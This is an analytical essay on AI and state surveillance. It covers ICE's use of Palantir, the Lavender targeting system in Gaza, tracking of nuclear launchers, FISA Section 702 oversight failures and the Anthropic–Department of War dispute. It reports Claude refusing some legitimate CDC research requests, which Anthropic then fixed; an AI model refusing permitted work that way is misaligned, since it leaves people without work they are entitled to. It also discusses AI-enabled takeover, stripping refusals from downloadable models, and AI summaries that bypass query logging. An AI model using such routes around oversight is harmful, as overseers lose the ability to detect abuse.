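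The complaint from Illinois and Chicago alleges that agents scanned people without suspicion and photographed bystanders and protesters, while DHS says that Mobile Fortify is constitutional. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, argues that software like his protects privacy because it can limit what each official sees and log every search (quoted in *Karp Sells Palantir as a Rights Guardian. Here's What It Runs*, from the newsletter Banner and Backbone). Such logs would help an investigator who was allowed to read them, but they don't show whether the agency should have had the data. *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that health officials improperly gave ICE data about millions of people and that ICE passed it on to Palantir. As for the voter records, Palantir says that nobody has ever integrated them into ELITE, and ICE's released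 documents don't show otherwise.

Epstein argues that automation means the government is "no longer limited by the number of people it employs". That is largely true of tracking people but not yet of arresting them. ICE had to send thousands of agents to Minnesota, and La Opinión reports that it hired more than 12,000 new employees, some of whom could reportedly use ELITE before passing their background checks. The tools made agents more productive but didn't replace any of them. ICE may also use other forces' officers. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that ICE plans to give a face-scanning app to potentially more than a thousand agencies.

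Some of the surveillance reached people whom immigration agents had no power to deport. Biometric Update's *IRS buys Clearview access in facial recognition reversal* cites an internal memo about protests outside an ICE detention centre in Newark. IRS staff working on an FBI-led operation used face recognition and tattoo databases to identify people, and examined payment records of demonstrators' possible backers. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) reports that court records in Maine show that data ICE holds on a person can feed into CBP's border screening. Someone who had only watched an arrest could then be questioned at the border months later, with no obvious connection between the two events.

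### Target selection in Gaza

The drone state lacked a list of targets. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Israel's army had used AI to produce one in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers described to him a system called Lavender, which rated residents by how likely they were to be militants and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 people. According to the officers, the army knew that about 10% of the markings were wrong, but those checking them often spent only about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Another system alerted officers when a marked man had entered his home, and the army often bombed him there with his family.

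Israel's army denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous and outsiders can't inspect the software, so nobody can independently verify how much the army relied on it. Part of the dispute is about wording, since a database that ranks people could serve as a target list if analysts spent only 20 seconds examining each target.

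If the officers' figures are right, one person could have checked all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days and approved some 3,700 mistakes. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of Israel's army, said in 2023 that people had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas a different AI system had produced 100 a day. Israel already had the aircraft and bombs, and in this case more information let the army use them much more. It didn't necessarily make the attacks more precise, although a military that used the same software with slower checks and stricter rules might have killed fewer civilians.

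### Finding missiles and submarines

States hide their weapons from each other for much the same reason dissidents hide from the police. A country's nuclear weapons deter an attack if enough of them would survive it to strike back. Many countries therefore put missiles on trucks that keep moving or on submarines that stay submerged. An enemy that could track all of these missiles might hope to destroy them in a single strike.

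Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that this protection was weakening. Missiles had become accurate enough to destroy hardened silos, and better sensors and data processing had made mobile weapons easier to find. AI adds to the second trend because it can help pick out launchers from an enormous number of radar images.

However, an attacker would need to be almost perfect to destroy every launcher. If each attempt has the same chance of success and is independent of the others, the chance of destroying them all is that chance raised to the power of the number of launchers.

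| Chance of destroying each launcher | All 10 launchers destroyed | All 100 launchers destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |

A country with ten launchers is at much greater risk from better tracking than one with a hundred. But the chances of finding each launcher may not be independent, because an attacker that broke into the network that sends them orders could learn where all of them were at once.

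Recent work has been more sceptical. Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI could also help the side that is hiding, for example by designing decoys to fool an enemy's software. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani write in *Foreign Affairs* (2025) that AI is unlikely to give any state the confidence to risk a first strike, partly because seawater limits what sensors can detect, however good the analysis. But Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that very powerful AI might find ways to detect and strike nuclear submarines, though he grants that this may not be feasible.

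The sceptics have the better case about large submarine fleets in the near future, because their argument rests on known physics, while Amodei's rests on abilities that no AI has yet shown. But tracking could be dangerous even if it doesn't work. A government that believes its launchers can be tracked may keep them ready to fire at short notice, or let local commanders launch without orders, and either would make an accidental war more likely.

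### Amodei's four tools of autocracy

Amodei's larger worry is that powerful AI could help someone seize power or keep it for good. He describes four tools:

- Fully autonomous weapons, such as swarms of armed drones that could defeat an army or follow every citizen around.
- Surveillance that breaks into computer systems, reads the world's communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so.
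- Propaganda from AI systems that get to know a person over years and use that knowledge to shape their opinions.
- Strategic advice on how to gain power, including how best to use the other three.

Amodei has in mind AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs in millions of copies, which he thinks could be only a year or two away. Today's systems fall well short of some of what he describes. They can infer a Reddit user's home town, but they are far from reliably detecting disloyalty that a person never shows in words or actions. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the subject, because his company supplies AI to American intelligence and defence agencies, though he names AI companies as a possible threat too.

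Surveillance and autonomous weapons would make up for each other's weaknesses. A state with only autonomous weapons couldn't work out whom to attack, but surveillance would let it identify targets. The weapons would give a state with only surveillance a way to stop a crowd without relying on officers who might refuse an order. Amodei's main fear about such weapons is that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

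He also suggests that surveillance and propaganda alone might be enough to take over a country. It might then never be obvious what was happening and when to respond. This seems more plausible for a takeover from within, which could work by blackmailing legislators and making well-timed concessions, than for a conquest from abroad. A foreign power would eventually have to give orders that people noticed. Even a domestic regime would need some way to deal with people who openly disobeyed.

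Amodei would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, but would allow autonomous weapons and strategic AI under close scrutiny because democracies may need them for defence. The surveillance ban would make it harder for a government to turn its weapons on domestic opponents, since it would know less about who they were. However, surveillance and weapons would be difficult to separate in practice because drones need cameras to find their targets. A country that bought a million drones to defend its borders could also use their cameras to monitor its own population.

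## How oversight of surveillance fails

A ban on domestic mass surveillance, such as the one Amodei proposes, works only if someone outside the agencies doing the surveillance can discover violations and stop them. Many countries already give this job to judges, legislators and inspectors. They have sometimes done it well, but they have also missed or tolerated serious abuses.

### Three causes of failure

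Oversight failure occurs when an overseer lacks the knowledge, the authority or the will to stop an abuse. An abuse here is any use of surveillance that breaks the rules or serves a purpose for which nobody granted the power. Three questions, asked in order, identify the cause:

1. Did the overseer know of the abuse, or have the records and the time to find it?
2. If so, could the overseer order the watcher to stop and expect obedience?
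3. If so, did the overseer give the order?

Oversight can fail because the overseer lacks knowledge or because she lacks will, and the first of these found missing, checked in that order, is the cause. Suppose a prosecutor signs sixty wiretap orders a day without reading them. If she has only eight minutes for each, she lacks knowledge. If she has plenty of time but prefers not to look, she lacks will. A bigger staff would help only in the first case.

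Oversight can work even when it permits surveillance that many people dislike. If a legislature openly votes for a camera on every corner and an independent court upholds the law, the decision may be bad, but the overseers knew what was happening and could have prevented it. Where no overseer exists, oversight fails because no one has the authority to provide it.

### How Section 702 works

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets American agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Congress enacted it in 2008, and PRISM, which Snowden exposed, operated under it. The programme has more overseers than most, so its failures are harder to blame on a simple lack of supervision. The process has five steps, according to PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of the Privacy and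 Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog:

1. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence ask the FISA Court, which does most of its work in secret, to approve the rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching their messages.
2. Analysts choose the targets, who must be foreigners outside the United States and likely to have foreign intelligence. No judge approves them one by one.
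3. The government orders phone and internet companies to hand over the targets' communications.
4. When an American writes to a target, the message goes into the same database. Agencies call this incidental collection.
5. Analysts search the database, sometimes by an American's name, phone number or email address.

Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the news site anoni.net. The FBI can search only data from targets relevant to its own national security investigations, about 3% of the total, or some 10,600 people, but it is also the agency most likely to investigate and arrest Americans.

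Step five causes most of the controversy. The FBI needs a court order to tap an American's phone, but not to search this database for her messages. The analyst must be seeking foreign intelligence, have a specific factual reason to expect the search to find some, and design the search to avoid retrieving other material unnecessarily. But until someone checks the search, only a colleague in the same agency decides whether it meets this standard.

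### The record of improper searches

The FBI's computers used to include Section 702 data in agents' searches unless the agents opted out. *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, by the pseudonymous newsletter writer Locke Step, reports that the FISA Court counted more than 278,000 improper searches in an April 2022 opinion. Agents had searched for people arrested during the George Floyd protests, suspects in the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

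The FBI changed the default in 2021 so that agents had to opt in. In April 2024 Congress wrote this and other internal reforms into law. An agent must now record a reason and get approval before searching for an American, and an FBI auditor and a Justice Department lawyer each review the search afterwards. The number of searches fell steeply.

| Year | FBI search terms identifying an American |
|---|---|
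| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The FBI's reported compliance is also high. PCLOB's staff put it at 98.66% for the first year under the new law, and the government's fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) gives 98.9%. If the higher rate applied to all of 2025, about 80 searches broke the rules that year.

At first, overseers failed to stop the older abuses because they did not know about them. Justice Department reviewers usually visited only 20 to 30 of the FBI's field offices, and they examined searches that agents had already made. When the FISA Court learned of the violations, it could have refused to approve the programme, but it demanded changes and let the searches continue. The judges may have expected the changes to work, and the fall in the number of searches suggests that they largely did, though critics can call the decision a failure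 of will.

### Searches that left no record

These compliance rates cover only searches the FBI identified as searches for Americans. In August 2024, Justice Department officials learned of a tool that let agents find Americans' messages without the required reason or approval, and without adding to the official count. This account comes from *FISA Section 702* (2026) by the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant requirement. The Justice Department later told the FISA Court that it had turned the tool off in early 2025.

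The tool was a filter that let agents pick out people who had been in contact with a foreign target and read their messages, according to WIRED reporting summarised in the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. For example, an agent might start with everything collected from a suspected Russian spy, then narrow the results to one American who had written to him.

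The American Prospect (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that the FISA Court found in March 2026 that the FBI, the NSA and the CIA were using similar filters, and told them to re-engineer these tools to comply with the rules on searching for Americans. The ruling is still secret. In April, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to publish it within 15 days. The law allows 180 days, and Banner and Backbone reports that the government missed that deadline too, on 13 September.

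The FBI's earlier filter exposed few new messages, but it made existing ones much easier to find. PCLOB's staff regard the privacy risk as minimal because the filtered messages were nearly always among the results of the first, broader search, so the agent could already see them. But an agent may not read everything a search returns. If it returns 50,000 messages, three from a woman in Ohio are hard to find until a filter picks them out. Making stored records easier to find is also the main effect AI has on them generally.

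The filters also make the compliance rate hard to interpret. Suppose the FBI made as many unlogged searches in 2025 as logged ones. Every unlogged search breaks the rule that agencies must keep a record, so the true compliance rate would be about 49% even if 98.9% of the logged searches were proper. Nobody has published the number of unlogged searches, and the Brennan Center thinks the figure for 2024 is probably unknowable.

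The Justice Department's auditors had the authority to examine every search, and apparently the will, but they didn't know about some searches because their list was incomplete. The department may have failed differently in the second case, since the Brennan Center says it seems to have approved the later tools. The FISA Court did better, because it learned of both sets of filters and objected, though only after agents had used them. Outsiders would know almost nothing about the second set if journalists had not learned of the ruling.

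### The agencies' case for renewal

The government's first argument for Section 702 is that it is useful. In 2025, 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief, the summary of intelligence that the president receives, contained information the NSA had collected under it. PCLOB's staff say that the programme has helped capture terrorists and protect infrastructure since 2023, and that searches for Americans helped avert threats to human life. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, told Congress that requiring a separate warrant for information the government had already collected would be a mistake (KIOS, *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear*, 2026).

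PCLOB's staff also worry that the safeguards may now be too strong. Justice Department officials told them that agents might be skipping justified searches because the forms are long, the audits are tiring and an honest mistake could damage a career. Some agents reportedly read through the data by hand to avoid running a formal search.

The 63% figure is good evidence for collecting foreigners' messages, which most critics in Congress accept, but weak evidence against requiring a warrant to search for an American's messages, because a report about a Russian general may have been written without such a search. The averted threats are more relevant, but their details are mostly classified, so the public can't tell how many of the searches involved would have been approved by a judge in time.

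At least one court has sided with the critics. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a federal district court in New York ruled that the government needs a warrant for such searches unless an established exception applies. The case is on appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*.

### A law that lapsed while collection went on

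Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date to force itself to review the programme periodically. In 2026 it failed to agree on a renewal. On 29 April the House of Representatives voted 235 to 191 for a three-year extension without a warrant requirement, but on 5 June the Senate declined, by 47 votes to 52, to take it up. A 45-day extension had meanwhile kept the law in force. In the latest vote, on 11 June, the House rejected a three-week extension by 198 to 218. Locke Step reports that Democrats refused to support any extension while Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, was acting director of national intelligence, and that 19 Republicans voted no because the bill had no warrant requirement.

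Section 702 of FISA lapsed on 12 June, but collection continued. *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that, under the original statute, orders the FISA Court has already issued stay in force until they expire. The latest approvals date from March 2026 and run until 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, who has since become director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the amount collected. He still wanted the law renewed promptly, in case companies stopped cooperating.

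Supporters of renewing Section 702 hope to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warning that the next Congress would pass a "very different 702". As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal, and they were still working on the defence bill in early December.

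Congress clearly has authority over the programme, but using it this way is slow and crude. If Congress had wanted to stop an abuse on 12 June, it would have had to pass a new law or wait nine months for the existing orders to expire. The House also debated the three-year extension under a rule that barred amendments, so members who wanted both the programme and a warrant requirement couldn't vote for both. If the renewal becomes part of the defence bill, they will have to accept it as written or oppose the whole bill.

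### Records that companies hold

A court at least approves the rules for Section 702 surveillance, but an agency that wants Americans' records from a company may not need a judge's approval. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, which usually means police need a warrant to go through someone's belongings. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to somebody else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled phone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979).

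Phone records reveal far more today than a list of dialled numbers did in 1979. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the police had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records from his phone companies, with about 100 data points a day. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that this was a search, which normally requires a warrant. The majority called its decision narrow. It covered seven days or more of phone-location history and left the third-party doctrine in place for ordinary bank and business records.

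*Chatrie v. United States* concerns a reverse search, in which police start with a place and ask who was there. After a robbery at a credit union in Virginia in 2019, a detective obtained a warrant requiring Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres. Google's first list covered 19 devices, and the police eventually asked for the names of three of the owners, including Okello Chatrie. A district judge found the warrant invalid because the police had no good reason to suspect everyone in the area, but she admitted the evidence because the detective had relied on the warrant in good faith. In April 2025 the full appeals court upheld that result in a single sentence, while its judges disagreed in separate opinions about whether a search had taken place. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to review the case.

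*Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both concern demands for data. Agencies can instead buy data from brokers, companies that collect and resell personal information, including location records from phone apps. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read *Carpenter* to require a warrant for purchased data. It said its staff had searched the location data it had bought on Americans five times in two and a half years. In January 2024 the NSA confirmed that it bought some records of Americans' internet use without warrants.

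Most of these purchases break no law that a court has clearly applied to them, so they aren't all abuses. The main gap in oversight is that no judge has to approve them, even if an official were to buy a critic's location history to gain leverage over him. Incomplete records also hinder oversight. In a report that the government released in 2023, advisers to the director of national intelligence recommended that the intelligence agencies catalogue the commercial data they were acquiring, because no complete list existed.

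AI makes the gap more important because it lets buyers analyse large sets of purchased data that would otherwise be of little use to them. More than two dozen advocacy groups made this argument in a November 2026 letter to Congress, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. A model can link a broker's file of a billion phone locations to addresses and other records, and work out who attends a mosque or visits a divorce lawyer for thousands of people at once.

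### Police searches of licence plates

Flock Safety, a company based in Atlanta, leases cameras that photograph every passing vehicle and record its licence plate, colour and make. Thousands of police agencies use them, and many let agencies elsewhere search the records from their cameras. Officers normally don't need a warrant to search. They type in a plate and a reason, and the system logs both.

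The police chief of Sedgwick, a small town in Kansas, used Flock cameras to track his former girlfriend and her new boyfriend 228 times over several months in 2023 and 2024. The system logged every search, but a police chief is usually the one who checks whether officers are misusing it, so no independent overseer saw the log in time. He later lost his state police certification.

Oversight can fail when officials have no authority over the person who misuses a surveillance system, as a case from Texas shows. In May 2025 an officer from Johnson County searched more than 83,000 Flock cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said his office was worried about her safety, but documents published later showed that officers had opened an investigation into the death of the fetus and discussed with prosecutors whether they could charge her. The search included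 cameras in Illinois, where abortion is legal and state law forbids sharing plate data to investigate it. Illinois officials could order Flock and the state's own police to change their settings, but they had no power to discipline an officer in Texas.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found other questionable searches in Flock's logs. It obtained records of about 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies and found that over 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests. Some of these may have concerned real crimes, but a logged reason such as "protest" is too short to show which. The logs were still far better evidence than anyone had about the FBI's filters.

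### When fewer people take part

Many abuses come to light because a participant reports them. Edward Snowden, who leaked secret NSA documents, was one contractor among thousands of people with access to such material. If AI reads and links the data, an agency needs fewer participants, which leaves fewer people who might object.

Suppose that each of *n* participants has a probability *p* of exposing an abuse in a given year, and that each decides independently. The chance that at least one does so is

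1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each person has a 0.1% chance of blowing the whistle in a given year, a group of 1,000 is more likely than not to produce a whistleblower within a year, but a group of ten probably won't produce one in a decade.

| Participants | Chance of exposure in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

The calculation overstates how likely a large group is to expose abuse, because it treats people's decisions as independent. They may all fear the same director or believe the same legal advice. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an agency is so intimidating that nobody will talk, and that otherwise each person has a 0.2% chance of talking within a year. Each person's average chance is still 0.1%, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 people exposes the abuse that year falls from 63% to 43%. For ten people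 it stays at about 1%, so a small team is still much less likely to be exposed than a large one.

Members of a small team will probably also be less willing to expose abuse. An official who needs only ten analysts can choose loyal friends, while one who needs 1,000 has to take most of the applicants with suitable skills. If each of the ten has a 0.01% chance of exposing the abuse in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 0.1%.

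Defenders of automation can reply that software can record every search, the reason for it and the results, whereas a Stasi officer who steamed open a letter might write nothing down. With complete logs, an inspector could find an abuse that everyone involved wanted to hide. This is a strong reply, and Flock's logs partly support it.

Oversight based on query logs can fail, as the FBI's filters show. The government's rules define a query as using "one or more terms" to retrieve information, and agencies have to log each term that identifies an American. The filters let agents reach the same messages a query would retrieve without making what the system counted as a new query. An AI system could create a similar problem on a larger scale. If it summarised everything the NSA had collected about a foreign target, an analyst could read about the target's American friends without typing in their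 names, and government lawyers might argue that nobody had made a query about an American.

Complete logs could also become too long for people to read. An auditor who spent ten minutes on each search could check all 7,413 of the FBI's searches in 2025 in about 1,200 hours, well under a year's work. An AI agent that made one search per second would make 31.5 million a year, and checking those at the same pace would take about 2,900 full-time auditors. The auditors could use AI to pick out suspicious entries, but a model that shared the searching agent's blind spots would tend to miss the same abuses. Oversight also requires that the agency being watched can't edit the log. AI companies and their models might also refuse to take part in an abuse, but this would help only if the agency couldn't easily switch to another model.

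### Overseers under surveillance

An overseer with the knowledge and authority to challenge an agency may still hesitate if it has compromising information about her. A senator who expects the FBI to have read her messages may avoid asking its director a hostile question, even if nobody has threatened her. By spying on an inquiry, an agency could also learn what investigators had found, whom they had interviewed and which documents to remove before they requested them.

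The FBI has improperly searched Section 702 data for members of Congress and a congressional chief of staff, according to the Brennan Center. There is no public evidence that the FBI used the results to influence any of them. Since 2024 the FBI has had to notify congressional leaders when it searches for a member, though its director can waive this requirement. It also needs the member's consent to run a search for a briefing about foreign spies who may be targeting that member.

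Staff at the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board report that the FBI's "sensitive" searches, which cover political, media and religious figures and organisations, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. Abuse would do the most political damage in this category. The increase doesn't prove abuse, because an agent may search for a politician's name to find out whether foreign hackers have broken into her email. An independent reviewer would have to read the justifications for all 839 searches to determine whether any were abusive.

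Agencies have also watched Congress in other ways. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five CIA employees had improperly accessed files belonging to Senate staff who were investigating the agency's torture of prisoners. The CIA's director, who had publicly dismissed the accusation, apologised. The senators still published a long summary of their findings, so surveillance doesn't always silence overseers.

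In December 2024, the Justice Department's inspector general reported that prosecutors looking for the sources of leaks in 2017 and 2018 had obtained phone or email records of two members of Congress and 43 congressional staff members. The records didn't include the contents of messages, so the third-party doctrine made them fairly easy to get. Prosecutors also asked judges to forbid some of the phone and email companies to tell their customers. The applications generally didn't mention that the customers worked for Congress, so judges who had the authority to refuse lacked information that might have made them hesitate.

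PCLOB should be able to investigate such cases for Congress and the public, but only one of its five seats is filled, and it needs three members for a quorum. President Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, which left one Republican, Beth Williams. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that the board issued its April report on Section 702 under a policy for operating without a quorum. An earlier board had authorised the project, but no board with a quorum voted on the findings.

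The staff's work deserves to be taken seriously, because they had access to classified material and published a lot of detail, including figures that the government's critics now use. But the president can remove the board's members, which gives them a reason to avoid offending him, and the remaining member had no colleague who could write a dissent. If the staff were too lenient about the filters, they may have lacked the will to be stricter, and outsiders can't check this while the court's ruling is secret.

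In Greece, people in government weakened the overseers' authority after the overseers began to find things out. The national intelligence service needed a prosecutor's approval to tap a phone. In 2021 there were 15,475 approvals on national security grounds, according to the annual report of ADAE, the independent authority that protects the privacy of communications. One prosecutor attached to the service was responsible for them all, about 62 per working day. She had less than eight minutes for each, so she could have learned very little about most cases.

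One of the people tapped was Nikos Androulakis, a member of the European Parliament who was running to lead an opposition party. He found out through an institution that the Greek government didn't control. In 2022 the European Parliament's technicians checked his phone and found that someone had also tried to infect it with Predator, a commercial spyware program. The government then admitted that the intelligence service had tapped him. The prime minister called the tap lawful but wrong, and denied that the state used Predator.

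ADAE, Greece's communications privacy authority, could once tell people afterwards that the intelligence service had tapped them. Parliament removed this power for national security cases in March 2021, after a journalist asked whether he was under surveillance. When ADAE started checking phone companies' records for other targets, the country's top prosecutor issued an opinion in January 2023 that it had no right to do so. In September 2023, party representatives in parliament replaced several of ADAE's members shortly before it was due to decide whether to fine the intelligence service.

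The Greek prosecutor lacked the time to learn what she was approving. ADAE later learned some of this and was willing to use it, but politicians and prosecutors restricted its authority. In April 2024, two and a half years after the tap on Androulakis began, Greece's highest administrative court ruled that the ban on telling people they had been tapped was unconstitutional.

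## AI companies and AI models as checks and as watchers

An agency that replaces its analysts with AI no longer depends on the analysts' willingness to do the work, but the company that supplies the AI can refuse to sell it for certain uses, and the model can refuse a task. The agency can avoid both checks by running a model that anyone can download and removing the model's tendency to refuse.

*The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, by Patel, gives examples of people whose refusal to act mattered. East German border guards didn't shoot at the crowds in 1989. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose instruments showed five American missiles, judged the alarm false and didn't pass it on. Whether a company or a model could play the same role became a practical question in 2026, when Anthropic refused terms demanded by the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name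 for the Department of Defense).

### What Anthropic refused

In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history of the dispute, most of which neither side contested. The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, since March 2025. The usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

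Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. It couldn't see what officials typed into Claude Gov, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. It had no way to find a breach itself, so it could object only if somebody told it of one.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Amodei, wrote to the department that AI changes what surveillance of Americans can do in ways existing law was not written to address. He also argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

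On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened otherwise to either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the two threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that the company endangers national security and the other that it is essential to national security.

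Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 4 March Anthropic received formal notice that it had been designated a supply chain risk. The same morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

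### Why two courts reached opposite results

Hegseth had used two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. On 9 March it sued in California over one and petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, over the other. The California court suspended the government's measures in March while the case went on, but the D.C. Circuit declined to in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit judges weighed a fairly contained financial risk to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

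| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile intent | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| Lack of notice beforehand | Violated due process | Harmless |
| Reason for the designation | Anthropic's criticism of the government | Its refusal of a contract term |
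| Result | Struck down | Upheld, 2–1 |

Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or otherwise subvert it. Congress passed it in 2010 with foreign attackers in mind. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic was such an adversary. The government had dropped its claim that the company had a back door into installed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models that nobody can fully inspect.

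FASCSA, passed in 2018, covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must imply malice because the words around it do. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports, from the company's later petition, that the majority took the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control". A company that trains a model controls how it behaves, so on this reading its motives don't matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA required the same malicious intent as Section 3252, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

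The wording of the statutes explains only part of why the courts disagreed, because the same First Amendment applies in both. Lin thought the government had wanted to make a public example of a critic, and relied on the government's own words, including a complaint in Michael's memorandum about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. majority, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, saw a failed negotiation and no causal link between Anthropic's public statements and the government's actions.

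The judges also differed on how much weight to give Claude's refusal of some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. According to Steptoe, the D.C. majority thought the refusals helped make it reasonable to fear that a model might stop cooperating during a battle.

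Lin's injunction still blocks the broader measures, but the department may use FASCSA to exclude Anthropic's products from its own contracts. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026)), and the court had not announced a decision by late November. Such requests usually fail, but Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks this one will probably succeed because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

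### Whether a supplier should have a veto

Patel, who sides with Anthropic, says that in Hegseth's place he would probably have turned down the contract too. He imagines Elon Musk supplying the military with satellite internet and reserving the right to cut it off if he decides that a war lacks Congress's approval. No military could rely on a service that its supplier might switch off, even under a condition that sounds reasonable. Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful uses.

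Michael told the court, as an example, that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. If so, an officer facing incoming missiles might have had to wait for someone at the company to answer the phone. This is a good argument about weapons but a much weaker one about mass surveillance, because a programme that monitors millions of people takes months to build, which leaves plenty of time to ask Congress or a court.

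Elected officials also have a better claim than a company to decide what the state may do. Voters can't remove Amodei, and a new owner or chief executive could drop both limits. But the government didn't need to punish Anthropic to escape its conditions. Lin observed that the department could choose another supplier, and Hegseth himself had said there were many.

Anthropic's case is that the law allows some surveillance that people think it forbids. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal" (WFMD). But agencies can buy Americans' location records without a warrant, and using Claude to work out from them who attends which church might well count as a lawful use, so a clause against mass surveillance could forbid uses that the law allows. Patel adds that agencies interpret the law for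 themselves, sometimes in secret. The NSA once collected nearly all Americans' phone records under a provision for records "relevant" to an investigation, on the theory that some of them might become relevant later.

The department can reply that, whatever it intended to do, it objected to the vagueness of the term "mass surveillance" and, on principle, to a company having a veto. That may be true, but the public would still be relying on the department's own reading of the law.

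The Electronic Frontier Foundation welcomed Lin's ruling but thinks privacy should not depend on closed-door contract talks between an AI company and the military (EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026)). It wants Congress to set the limits. This seems right, since a statute would bind every supplier and resolve the objection about elected officials. Until Congress acts, a supplier's refusal is one of the few limits on analysing data that agencies may lawfully hold.

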